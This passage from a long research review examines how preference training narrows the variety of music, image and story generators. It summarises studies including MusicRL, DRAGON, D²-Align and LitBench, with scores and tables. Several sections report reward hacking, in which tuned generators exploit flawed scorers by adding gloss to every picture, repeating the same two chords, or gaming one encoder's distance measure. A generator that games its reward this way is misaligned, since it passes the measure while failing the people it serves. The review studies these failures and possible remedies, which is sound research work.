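The simplest way for developers to avoid much of this narrowing is to strengthen the KL penalty. Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 in the three-style example raises the share of waltzes from 0.4% to 18% but lowers the average score from 0.98 to 0.84. No value of β would raise the share of waltzes above its original 25%, because the penalty can only hold the generator near its starting mix.

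Xiao and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability widely. The best mix then depends only on the scores and is 41/34/25, whatever the generator made before. In practice, the bonus also gives some probability to nonsense, and there are many possible nonsense outputs. They therefore limit the bonus to outputs to which the original model assigns a reasonably high probability. In tests on two language models, this cut the mismatch between the models' output and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

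*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the output's current probability, which makes shares proportional to rewards. The shares in the example would become 43/35/22. This is harder to justify for scores learned from votes, because only the differences between those scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would preserve those differences but turn the mix into almost equal thirds.

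The remedy from GX-Chen and colleagues raises the scores of good outputs that the original model rarely produced, until all the good outputs are equally probable. Someone still has to choose the cutoff score for a good output. With a cutoff of 0.8 and β = 0.1, ballads and dance tracks would each make up about half of the output, and waltzes would make up 0.2%.

Developers can also reward variety directly. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that favours good but rare answers when choosing preference pairs, and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. For image models, *GARDO* (2025) adds a variety-aware step to reinforcement learning. These methods are evidence against the claim that preference training must narrow a generator's output. But a novelty score is also an imperfect measure, and a generator could score well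 on it by producing songs that are merely odd.

When listeners disagree, the solution is instead to let the score depend on the listener or the request. In the A, B and C example, three separate reward models could give everyone their favourite style and split the total output 40/35/25, though each listener would still hear only one style. But each reward model learns from fewer votes, so over-optimization starts sooner. As with image generators, a more detailed prompt also reduces the influence of average taste on the output.

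Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to find where listeners disagree. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single number, and a wide range indicates a divisive output. They made a chatbot's reward model safer by using these ranges to penalize answers that would score badly under some of the standards behind the votes. A music developer who did the same would favour the inoffensive compromise even more, and would do better to use the ranges to decide which songs to offer to different audiences.

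Prompting can recover some variety without retraining. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model for five answers with a probability for each, and reported 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as with an ordinary request. The probabilities may add little, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this prompt did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for many answers.

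### Predictions that experiments can check

The reweighting formula predicts that, for any two styles, the logarithm of the factor by which their ratio changes should equal the difference in their scores divided by β, so halving β should double that logarithm. A researcher could test this by training copies of one music generator at several values of β, sorting the songs by style, and checking whether the shares change as predicted. If they don't, either training stopped short of the optimum or something other than the scores is changing the mix.

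Such an experiment needs a comparison model that gets the same amount of extra training without any votes. Otherwise, researchers might attribute to the votes a change in variety that came from imitating the training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, or by how similar the answers are on average. They found that fine-tuning on human survey answers and computer programs moved language models towards the variety of the human data, including some models that had started out too varied. Imitation can therefore narrow or broaden a generator's output, depending on the model and the examples.

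To test the compromise effect, researchers could train one generator on everybody's votes and others on the votes of separate groups. The pooled generator should produce less work in divisive styles, even those with many devoted fans. To test typicality bias, they could compare a generator trained on ordinary preference pairs with one trained on pairs selected so that the more familiar work wins only half the time. If the bias matters, the second generator should preserve more variety at the same divergence.

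Over-optimization is the easiest prediction to check in principle. Developers could save copies of a generator throughout training and ask new listeners, rather than the reward model, to compare them. Win rates should rise and then fall. To check for repetition, some listeners could hear twenty songs from each copy instead of one.

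## Training experiments on music and image models

Google DeepMind ran an early large test of preference training in music. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) started with MusicLM, a Google model that turns a written description into a short clip, and tuned it on 300,000 choices its users had made between clips. Listeners usually preferred the tuned models' clips, but the researchers didn't measure whether those clips had become more alike. Several later experiments on music and images did measure variety, and it often fell sharply when models were strongly optimized for a score.

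### Tuning on users' votes

Google offered MusicLM on a public website. Each prompt produced two 20-second clips, and users could give a trophy to the one they preferred. They were not told what to listen for. Cideron and colleagues kept only the votes of people who had played both clips. They trained a reward model on 285,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 15,000, and it predicted the user's choice in 60% of the test pairs.

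The team then judged 156 of the pairs and also agreed with the users 60% of the time. The researchers compare this with 73% to 77% agreement on text summaries, and attribute the difference to the subjectivity of musical taste. The reward model might still be able to improve, because two listeners agree with each other less often than either agrees with the majority. If 72% of listeners prefer the more popular clip in every pair, two listeners picked at random will agree 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). A reward model that always identified the more popular clip would then be right 72% of the time. This assumes that the team's taste was typical of the users', and with only 156 pairs the highest possible accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 80%.

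Matching the prompt seems to have mattered little to these users. A separate model scored how well each clip matched its prompt, and users chose the higher-scoring clip only 51.6% of the time. They chose the clip with the better predicted sound quality 53.3% of the time. Limiting the reward model's input to 3–5 seconds of audio lowered its accuracy from 60% to 56%, so some of what users liked took longer than that to emerge.

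Cideron and colleagues tuned MusicLM in three ways. They tuned MusicRL-R with the scores for prompt match and sound quality, MusicRL-U with the reward model built from votes, and MusicRL-RU with the two scores first and then the reward model. Raters with more than six years' experience listening to varied music compared the results on 101 prompts, giving 303 ratings for each pair of models.

| Model | Compared with | Win rate, ignoring ties |
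|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R (prompt match and sound quality) | MusicLM | 83% |
| MusicRL-U (user votes) | MusicLM | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU (both) | MusicLM | 87% |
| MusicRL-RU | MusicRL-R | 66% |
| MusicRL-RU | MusicRL-U | 62% |

MusicRL-R, which used no user votes, won 65% of its comparisons with MusicLM, tied 22% and lost 13%. Its 83% win rate excludes ties.

The votes may still have been as useful as the other scores. The researchers asked raters to consider prompt match, sound quality and overall appeal, and had trained MusicRL-R on the first two. The users who voted had no such instructions and might have judged the models differently. In direct comparisons, raters preferred MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U about equally often. They preferred MusicRL-RU to both, which suggests that the votes contain information that the other scores don't.

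Training on the vote-based reward led to over-optimization in fewer than 2,000 steps, while the other rewards took about 10,000 steps to optimize. Further training on the vote-based reward could drastically reduce how well the music matched its prompt. Cideron and colleagues chose which saved versions to test by checking the scores and listening to the output, so the win rates are for models taken from a good point in training.

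The researchers tracked KL divergence as a rough guide to how much of the original model's ability survived, but a model can lose much of its variety even when the divergence is small. The raters couldn't have detected such a loss either, because they heard only one clip from each model at a time.

### Machine scores and human listeners

During training on votes, MusicRL's average reward score rose from −1.5 to more than 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a three-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 95%, well above the 74% that MusicRL-U achieved with raters. The comparison is rough because the raters weren't the voters and may not have heard the highest-scoring version.

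In *DRAGON*, Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) collected 2,301 ratings from 63 people on 1,676 AI-generated clips and trained a scorer to predict the ratings. They then used the scorer's output to tune a diffusion model that generates instrumental music. At each step the model made two clips for every prompt, and training moved it towards the higher-scoring clip and away from the other.

The scorer rated the tuned model's clip above the original model's 85.2% of the time, while 21 listeners preferred the tuned model 60.2% of the time. The listeners' figure would probably be lower even with a perfect scorer, because a clip that most people prefer will still lose some individual votes. The listeners also heard only five-second snippets, which would make real differences harder to notice.

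A second tuned model gives better evidence that the scorer was at fault. Bai and colleagues trained it without human ratings, rewarding clips that were close to a collection of licensed recordings. They measured closeness with Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which compares two sets of music by the average and spread of their embeddings. This model did worse than the first with the scorer, at 78.3%, but the same listeners chose it 61.0% of the time, at least as often as they chose the first.

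In *SMART* (2025), Jonason, Casini and Sturm used Audiobox Aesthetics, a public scorer from Meta trained on people's ratings of ten-second clips. Meta hasn't disclosed what music the raters heard or what musical training they had. The generator writes piano pieces as notes, which software plays using recorded piano samples. The researchers could therefore change the sound without changing the composition, and the scores were quite sensitive to sound. The average "content enjoyment" score for the same ten pieces ranged from 5.3 to 6.6 out of ten, depending on which set of samples the software used.

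The scorer also rates some styles of music higher than others. A recording of a Chopin waltz scored 7.60, and one of John Cage's sonatas for prepared piano scored 5.96. After tuning, the generator's pieces often outscored professional recordings, which Jonason and colleagues treat as a limitation of the scorer.

Fourteen people from a university computer science department rated 30 excerpts each, half from the original model and half from the tuned one, and the tuned excerpts scored 1.22 points higher on a ten-point scale. The tuned model's pieces had more notes, fewer gaps and a wider range of loudness. Jonason and colleagues excluded silent outputs from the analysis, but the original model also produced some pieces with very few notes, so part of the gain may come from fixing obvious failures. The panel is too small and too unusual to establish much about audiences in general.

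Two systems from 2026 have less human evidence behind them. WanSong's developers trained separate reward models for musicality, lyric accuracy and prompt match. The *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* gives no comparison of the model before and after preference training, though, so the contribution of that stage is unknown. Nor does it report any measure of variety. It compares the finished model with its rivals, and the result depends on the scorer:

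| Musicality scorer | WanSong | Suno v5 |
|---|---|---|
| SongBench | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| SongEval | 4.55 | 4.56 |
| WanSong developers' own scorer | 5.49 | 4.18 |

The developers argue that the two outside scorers were trained on too few songs to be reliable (about 11,000 for SongBench and 2,000 for SongEval, compared with 80,000 for their own). They may be right, but if the people who labelled songs for their scorer share the tastes of those who labelled songs for the reward models, its scores would favour WanSong even if the wider public didn't.

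*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) describes a small model built for a competition, with TuneJury as its scorer. The developers gave the model each training clip's score along with its description, so that they could later ask for music with a high score. They also used curated retraining, with the scorer in place of users. They had the model generate new clips and trained it further on the top tenth by score.

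The average TuneJury score rose from −0.39 to +0.53, and most of the overall improvement came from retraining on the best clips. A short stage of preference training near the end, intended to improve the match with the prompt, had no effect distinguishable from noise. These are all machine scores, and TuneJury was used both to select clips and to score the results, so its score could have risen without people liking the music any better. The distance from real music also fell, from 0.60 to 0.42. This distance is a form of FAD, which takes spread into account, so the drop is weak evidence against a severe loss of variety.

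### When music narrows

Jonason and colleagues tested the effects of overtraining by repeating their piano experiment with 1,000 rounds of training instead of 200, and then again without a KL penalty. The aesthetic score rose, but variety collapsed.

As evidence of the collapse, the researchers averaged the piano rolls (charts of which notes sound at which moment) of 1,000 pieces from each model. The average is a blur unless the pieces share notes at the same moments, in which case a pattern appears. The patterns grew much more distinct as the training became more aggressive. This method doesn't rely on embeddings, but it doesn't measure how much variety the model lost. It could also miss other kinds of sameness, such as one melody in many different keys. The listening test covered only the mild version, so it's unknown whether people would have noticed or minded the repetition.

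Bai and colleagues measured the loss of variety with the Vendi score, another effective number. A set of clips scores 10 if it is as varied as ten completely different ones. They used FAD as a reward in two ways. The per-song version cuts each clip into short pieces and compares those pieces with the reference collection, so each clip gets its own reward. The whole-set version compares a batch of clips with the collection and gives the batch one reward. Variety fell by an average of 17.7% with the per-song rewards and 3.2% with the whole-set rewards.

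Suppose one in ten pieces in the reference collection is a slow waltz. A generated waltz may be further from the collection's average than a pop song is, in which case the per-song reward will always favour the pop song. Under the whole-set reward, a batch with no waltzes has the wrong spread, so adding one can improve the match.

The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of training didn't change the model equally. With the same encoder (the network that turns audio into embeddings) and the same reference music, per-song training reduced its target distance by 47%, from 30.8 to 16.3, while whole-set training reduced its target distance by 8%, from 8.26 to 7.58. The distances are on different scales, but a model that training has barely changed will keep most of its variety.

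Developers can also reward variety. When Bai and colleagues trained on the Vendi score alone, it rose by 41%, but the music became distorted. When they chose at random between the Vendi score and the aesthetic score at each training step, both improved. However, the improvement in quality is again the scorer's estimate, and the listening test didn't include this model.

These variety scores also depend on the encoder. One model was trained to match the reference collection as measured by one encoder. It beat the original in 70.5% of comparisons by that measure, but in only 1.0% when a second encoder was used to measure the match. A generator can evidently exploit a measure of a whole collection, just as it can exploit a score for a single song, so a rise in variety is more convincing when it appears on a measure not used in training.

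### Restoring variety in live accompaniment

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) studied a model that plays chords under a live melody without knowing which note comes next. Its reward measured how well the chords fitted the melody, not their popularity, but the same kind of collapse occurred. The model learned to repeat a few simple chords that fitted most melodies. Such repetition is a particular nuisance for a musician who is improvising with a machine.

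To fix this, the researchers trained a second network, called a discriminator, alongside the chord model. The discriminator learned to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in real songs, and the model received extra reward for sequences the discriminator classified as real. If the model plays two chords far more often than real songs do, the discriminator can use those chords to identify the model's output, and the reward for using them drops. The researchers updated the discriminator only when the chord model was doing well against it, because the model learns nothing useful from a discriminator that always identifies its output.

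| Source of the chords | Share of melody that fits the chord | Variety (Vendi score) |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained by imitation only | 37% | 29.5 |
| Model tuned on the harmony reward | 48% | 20.8 |
| Model tuned on the harmony reward with a discriminator | 50% | 26.6 |
| Human-written songs | 73% | 27.9 |

Tuning on harmony alone reduced variety by almost a third. Adding the discriminator restored about two thirds of that loss, and harmony improved slightly. On songs from a collection not used in training, the discriminator raised variety from 8.0 to 11.3, about the same as in the human-written versions. It had a similar effect with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, which on its own had reduced variety even more. The harmony-only version already had a small KL penalty and a bonus for randomness. Doubling the discriminator's weight made harmony worse and didn't add variety.

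One weakness is that the variety measure uses an encoder from one of the reward models to compare how similar chord sequences are. That encoder learned which chords go with which melodies, and musicians might group the sequences differently.

Twelve experienced players improvised with three systems without knowing which was which. They gave the version with a discriminator the highest average rating for how well the harmony matched, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. One said of a system tuned on harmony without a discriminator that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". That earlier system had trained on fewer songs, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator, but the comment does show that a player can notice repetition within a few minutes.

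The discriminator measures variety against a collection of existing songs, so it pushes the model back towards the mix of chords in those songs. This suits an accompanist but would be less useful to a developer who wanted music unlike anything in the collection.

### Who votes on pictures

Image researchers have large public collections of votes, and most experiments use one of a few scorers built from them. The people whose votes were used differ quite a lot between scorers.

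Kirstain and colleagues released the Pick-a-Pic dataset in 2023. They collected it through a public web app, where visitors typed their own prompts, saw two pictures and chose the better one or called a tie. The voters were therefore people who enjoy playing with image generators, and like most of Suno's users, they were judging the results of their own prompts. PickScore is the scorer trained on their choices.

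The Human Preference Score (HPS) is a version of CLIP trained on the choices of hired annotators, who compared pictures that several models had made for the same prompts. Like CLIP, HPS turns the prompt and the picture into embeddings and measures how similar they are. The training adjusted the model so that pictures the annotators preferred scored higher.

LAION, a nonprofit that publishes data for AI research, trained its aesthetic predictor on numerical ratings rather than paired choices. Some ratings came from users of a photography contest website, and others from people rating AI-generated pictures online. The predictor takes only the picture as input, so it doesn't reward a generator for following the prompt. A generator tuned on it can raise its score by making every subject look like a contest photograph.

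None of these groups is a random sample of people who look at pictures, but their tastes have wide influence because many researchers tune generators on the same few scorers. If two developers use the same scorer, their models may become more alike even if they started with different training data.

### Preference mode collapse

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe how a tuned image model can converge on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, such as ones that all share a style or are all overexposed. They call this preference mode collapse and regard it as a kind of reward hacking that tests of individual pictures can miss.

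To measure it, they wrote 3,200 prompts that ask for specific and varied things, 800 for each of four properties: faces, artistic style, layout and tone. A face prompt might ask for an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows, and a tone prompt for a dimly lit scene. Each property has its own measure:

- For faces, it's the average similarity between all the faces according to face recognition software, so lower is better.
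- For style, the software finds the real painting nearest to each generated one, and uses the number of different matches to estimate how much of a large art collection the generator covers.
- For layout, it compares the positions of objects across several pictures made from the same prompt.
- For tone, it adds up the variation in brightness, contrast and colour saturation.

They tuned FLUX.1 Dev, an open image model, on HPS with three existing methods and one of their own, which they call D²-Align.

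| Model | HPS score | Similarity of faces | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO achieved the highest score and lost the most variety. Its style coverage fell by three quarters and its variation in tone by more than half. DanceGRPO ranked second in both score and lost variety. Both models drew nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and both kept their usual look when the prompt asked for black and white.

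Human evaluators also noticed the narrowing. Chen and colleagues showed 20 evaluators sets of pictures from all five models and asked which model best reflected the variety requested. For tone, the evaluators chose the untuned FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. This is a useful check because the study's other evidence of narrowing comes from software.

In one example, a generator produced an oily, over-rendered picture from a prompt that called for minimalism. A human evaluator gave it a low mark for the mismatch, but it scored highly on HPS, which is known to overrate smooth, glossy images. A generator trained on such scores learns to add gloss whatever the prompt says.

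D²-Align tries to correct the scorer before tuning the generator. Chen and colleagues had noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a glossy picture's prompt lowered its score, so they looked for a general adjustment that would do the same job for any prompt. Their method has two stages:

1. The generator stays fixed while the software learns a single vector, a list of numbers the same length as a prompt's embedding. Adding the vector to the embedding gives one altered prompt, and subtracting it gives another. The corrected score compares the picture with a third point, which the software finds by starting at the subtracted version and travelling one and a half times the distance to the added version. Training picks the vector that gives the untuned generator's pictures the highest corrected scores.
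2. The vector stays fixed, and ordinary training tunes the generator on the corrected score.

The first stage presumably works by giving the generator's existing pictures higher scores, which leaves less to gain from making them glossier. D²-Align scored lower on HPS than the collapsed models but produced more varied images than any of them. In a separate test on ordinary prompts, the 20 evaluators picked its image as the best of five 48.2% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

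Shorter training may explain a good part of D²-Align's advantage. D²-Align tuned the generator for 20 steps, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO ran for 300. SRPO, which also ran for 20 steps but without the correction, kept most of its variety and covered more styles than FLUX had, although its HPS score fell. Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that adding their vector to DanceGRPO, with its usual settings, also reduced the collapse.

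Adding a second scorer helped in some respects. When the researchers added CLIP score to Flow-GRPO's HPS reward, its style coverage recovered from 0.044 to 0.133, and its faces became as varied as the untuned model's. DanceGRPO's faces also became more varied, but its style coverage fell slightly. A second scorer with different faults makes it harder for a generator to exploit the faults of either, but doesn't prevent it entirely.

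### The same score with more or less variety

Kang and colleagues found that models trained to the same score can differ greatly in variety depending on the training method, so developers can choose a method as well as when to stop. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image model, on LAION's aesthetic predictor, and allowed each method the same limited number of queries to it. The results are averages over three runs.

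| Method | Aesthetic score | Match with prompt (ImageReward) | Average distance between pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| Kang and colleagues' method | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

The two methods' aesthetic scores were almost identical, but the pictures from SEIKO, an earlier method, differed from one another less than half as much as the other method's. They also matched their prompts much less well according to ImageReward, a scorer trained on human preferences that, unlike the aesthetic scorer, takes the prompt into account. Both methods used a KL penalty, so using one does not guarantee that pictures will stay varied or match their prompts.

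The reweighting formula gives one best mix of outputs for each combination of reward and penalty strength, so two methods that both reached it would produce the same variety. Actual training uses approximations and stops early, so it may not reach that mix. A diffusion model, for example, makes a picture in many steps, but the scorer can score only the finished image. Kang and colleagues use a fast second model to predict the finished image from a half-made one, and they give less weight to the earliest steps, where these predictions are least reliable. They also keep training on a store of earlier pictures, which stops the generator from forgetting good pictures that it now rarely makes.

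This method still involved a trade-off between score and variety. Removing the store of earlier pictures raised the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 and reduced the average distance between pictures from 0.58 to 0.56. The researchers also compared several methods while varying the strength of the KL penalty. At any given score, their method mostly gave more variety and a better match with the prompt. A developer still has to choose a balance between score and variety, or offer users more than one model, as Suno does with v6-wild.

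Software calculated all the quality and variety figures in these comparisons. Nobody asked people whether they preferred a set of pictures with an average distance of 0.53 to one with 0.24.

### Faulty scorers and accurate ones

Training can make a generator's output less varied in two ways. If the scorer overrates some feature, such as gloss, training adds that feature to everything. Even when every score is correct, the reweighting formula gives popular styles a larger share of the output, so a better scorer would fix only the first problem.

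Most of the collapse that Chen and colleagues measured seems to come from errors in the scorer. Their prompts specify different faces, styles and tones, so an accurate scorer would give a glossy picture a lower score when the prompt called for minimalism. A generator tuned on such a scorer would have to produce as many styles as its users requested. Accurate scores should narrow the output mainly for vague prompts, such as "a castle", where many different pictures would satisfy the request and one kind is slightly more popular. Only the layout measure comes close to testing this, because it compares several pictures made from one prompt. Flow-GRPO's layout variety fell from 0.563 to 0.389, but the scorer may have wrongly favored certain layouts too.

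The live accompaniment experiment is harder to classify. The two chords did fit the melody, so the reward measured harmony largely correctly, but it left out variety, which musicians also wanted. A vote on a whole performance might have accounted for variety, because people can hear repetition within a piece and mark it down. Votes on single pieces would still miss repetition from one piece to the next.

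None of these experiments isolates the effect of accurate scores, because each used a trained model or a formula in place of the audience during tuning, and its errors could have contributed to any loss of variety. *DRAGON*, which used both per-song and whole-set rewards, comes closest to testing whether judging works one at a time reduces variety, but the two kinds of training changed the generator by very different amounts.

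New votes could help separate the causes. After tuning, researchers could identify which kinds of output had become common for a vague prompt and which had nearly disappeared, then ask people who hadn't voted before to choose between examples of each. If people mostly chose the common kinds, the generator's output would reflect their taste, and a more accurate scorer wouldn't bring the others back. If they chose both kinds equally often, the scorer would be the cause.

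## Training writing models on upvotes, clicks and reader votes

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with 18.9 million subscribers, users post premises and others reply with short stories. The forum has collected more than a million stories, each with a public upvote count. Researchers have used these counts to train models that judge fiction and models that write it. Meta and two Chinese platforms have also trained models to write advertisements and headlines using their users' clicks. Those models run in live products, so the companies could measure how audiences responded.

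### From upvotes to a judge of stories

An upvote count depends partly on how long a story has been visible. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this effect before training any models. They discarded stories with fewer than ten upvotes, paired stories written for the same prompt, and dropped pairs whose counts differed by less than 25%. They then kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one, since an older story may lead because it has had more time to collect votes.

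The longer story still won in 65% of the remaining pairs. The researchers therefore grouped the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

To check that this filtering helped, they trained the same small reward model on cruder data. With 395,000 pairs that weren't controlled for timing, its accuracy levelled off at 65%. With over a million pairs controlled for timing but not length, it reached 70% and usually gave the longer story the higher score. The filtered training set had some advantage because the test pairs had passed through the same filters, but the cruder sets were nine times and more than twenty times its size.

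The timing rule discards every pair in which the older story won on merit, and it can't correct for the advantage a newer story gets by appearing just as its thread becomes popular.

The best trained judge agreed with reader votes on 78% of LitBench's test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the language models tested without special training, agreed on 73%, and small open models on 56% to 60%. MusicRL's reward model reached only 60% on songs, but its task was harder because it had to predict one listener's choice, whereas LitBench combines many readers' votes and leaves out the pairs with the closest counts.

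Fein and colleagues also read 50 of the pairs to see what kinds of stories won. The popular stories often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. The less popular ones tended to be dry or confusing, such as a science-fiction tale with too many characters, but they weren't generally ungrammatical. These preferences are reasonable for a forum of very short stories, but a generator trained on these votes would probably work badly for a writer who wants a slow, quiet piece.

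The researchers then tested the judge on new stories and new readers. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked out the highest- and lowest-scoring stories. Crowdworkers preferred the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at the same task.

So upvotes contain some information that carries over to other readers and to AI-written stories. But this test compared the top and bottom of 64 stories, and a 57–41 split is a difference of only 0.33 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. The stories may have been too similar for the choice to matter much, or the judge may have learned preferences specific to Reddit users, who reportedly skew male, educated and middle-aged. In both cases, a developer who trained a writing model against this judge should expect readers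 to notice much less improvement than the score suggests.

Developers are already using these votes outside fiction. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a general reward model trained partly on LitBench pairs, so one forum's taste can affect models built for many other tasks.

### A judge trained on professional edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used professional writers' corrections instead of votes. Their data contain 1,282 AI-written paragraphs and their edited versions, with quality scores for both. The writers made about eight edits per paragraph, correcting clichés, purple prose, clumsy sentences, needless exposition and passages that spelled out what a reader should infer.

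Each edit produces a preference pair that mostly reflects a preference about prose, because the edited paragraph tells much the same story as the draft. Two Reddit stories, by contrast, can differ in plot, humour and prose all at once.

The researchers trained a judge on 1,000 of the paragraphs and compared it with other models on several collections of paired texts, where guessing would score 50%.

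| Judge | AI drafts and edited versions | AI and human writing | Award-winning authors and their imitators | Public votes on chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on edits | 73% | 100% | 67% | 51% |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 54% | 90% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 8% | 48% | 55% |
| o3 | 41% | 68% | 68% | 60% |

Experts made the choices in the first three columns. GPT-4o almost always chose the AI text over the human text, while the edit-trained judge almost never did. The judge's 73% on edited drafts is better evidence that it learned something about prose, because software that only detects AI writing also scored 100% when comparing AI text with human text.

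The last column is the most relevant to popularity because its votes come from LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots' answers. The edit-trained judge predicted these votes about as well as a coin toss. One explanation is that professionals and the public want different things from writing. But no judge in the table did better than 60%, so the votes may just be hard to predict, and Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that they are noisy. Separating these explanations would require professionals and members of the public to read the same passages without knowing who wrote them.

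Professional writers tended to prefer the texts that the edit-trained judge scored higher. A model produced 20 revisions of each of 100 AI drafts, and the writers ranked the draft, a random revision and the revision the judge scored highest. With 1 as the best rank, the drafts averaged 2.26, the random revisions 2.09 and the top-scoring revisions 1.58. Agreement was higher when the scores were further apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% when they differed by more than three points.

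The nine writers who did the ranking came from the mailing lists of leading American creative-writing programmes, and the people who edited the original paragraphs had similar training. The score is therefore also a kind of vote, by a small group with a shared education. It suits a writer who wants to remove the usual faults of AI prose, but a writer of pulp thrillers might prefer the votes of Reddit readers.

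### Training the writer on upvotes

Midjourney researchers and a colleague at New York University used Reddit's votes to train the generator itself. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) turned 421,330 stories from r/WritingPrompts into preference pairs and tuned two small language models on them with DPO. They also tried a version of DPO that weights each pair by how unusual the higher-voted story is, measured by its average distance from the other stories for the same prompt.

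Suppose a prompt has three stories, with average distances of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45 from the others. The method rescales these distances so that the smallest becomes zero and the total equals the number of stories, giving weights of 0, 0.75 and 2.25. If the most typical story wins its pair, that pair has no effect on training. A win by the most unusual story counts three times as much as a win by the middle one.

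The votes behind these pairs were noisier than LitBench's. Half the stories in the source data had two upvotes or fewer, and the researchers describe no correction for timing, though they chose pairs at least five votes apart where possible.

In the test, each model wrote four stories for each of 1,000 prompts. A reward model trained on upvotes scored the stories' quality, and embeddings were used to measure their variety in content and style. Compared with a model trained only to imitate the forum's stories, ordinary DPO raised the quality score and either left variety unchanged or reduced it. This comparison is a fairly direct test of what upvotes add to imitation, and it suggests that training on them can make a model's stories less varied but doesn't always do so.

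Weighting the pairs recovered variety with little loss in score. The best model's stories were nearly as varied in content as the human ones, and its quality score was close to GPT-4o's. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports 23% more variety and a 5% lower score. For a prompt about a trembling new king, GPT-4o repeatedly wrote about nervous new leaders and their reassuring partners. The weighted model wrote about a president who cannot bring himself to kill, a bear prince facing an arranged marriage, and a child whose family hunts sea spirits.

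The reward model gave the chatbots' stories higher quality scores than the forum's human-written stories, although it had learned from votes on that forum. The higher scores may be accurate, since many of the human stories had hardly any upvotes, or the reward model may overrate polish. Its predictions correlated only moderately (0.51) with the actual ranking of stories.

Five of the study's own authors compared sets of four stories, reading summaries without knowing which model had written them, and chose the set that contained the best story. They preferred the weighted model to GPT-4o by 68% to 24%. Its lead over ordinary DPO, 50% to 34%, was not statistically significant. The judges also rated its sets more varied than ordinary DPO's by 62% to 26%, although they agreed with one another little more than chance would predict.

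Judging a set of stories by its best one favours variety, because a mixed set is more likely to contain a standout. The test suits a writer who wants several ideas and will discard most of them. It is less relevant to someone who asks for one story and reads it.

### Rewarding variety across a set of stories

The weighting method did much worse when another group retrained it on their own data. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026), fewer than 2% of its stories were complete, and human raters gave its stories 1.8 out of 5 for quality. Chung and colleagues had found that quality dropped when each prompt had only a few stories to learn from, which may partly explain the result. In any case, the method seems to depend heavily on its training data.

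Solati Dehkordi and Lampos propose a reward that depends on a whole group of stories. Their model writes ten stories for a prompt, and a second language model labels each one with one of nine genres, three tones and three styles. A story gets a higher reward if its labels fit an even spread, such as four stories in one tone and three in each of the others. It also gets a higher reward for names that don't appear in the rest of the group, which is meant to reduce the recurring names in AI fiction. A story gets these rewards only if it passes at least two of three checks: it follows the prompt, reaches an ending and contains no commentary about itself.

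The model first received extra training on novels and stories to broaden its range. After both training stages, sets of ten stories covered an average of 3.4 genres, up from 1.9, and the share of complete stories rose from 73% to 98.5%. Human raters gave the new model 4.0 for quality and 3.9 for variety. The average distance between stories rose from 0.125 to 0.226, still below the 0.297 for human stories on the same prompts.

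Rewarding embedding distance directly raised the distance slightly further, to 0.230, but the stories used no more styles than the original model's. A developer who tracked only the distance would have thought this version was at least as varied.

This is evidence that developers can train for variety without ruining quality, but it is little evidence about popularity. The researchers used Reddit scores to help filter their data, but no part of the reward predicts what readers will like. The even spread may also not be what the writer wants. For example, someone who asks for a story about a funeral may not want three or four comic ones.

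*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories became less varied even under training methods designed to preserve diversity. Its preliminary diagnosis is that training amplifies preferences hidden in the data. If readers slightly favour stories that open with dialogue, for example, a model could start nearly every story that way while varying the plot and vocabulary enough to score as diverse on embedding distance.

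### Meta's advertisement writer

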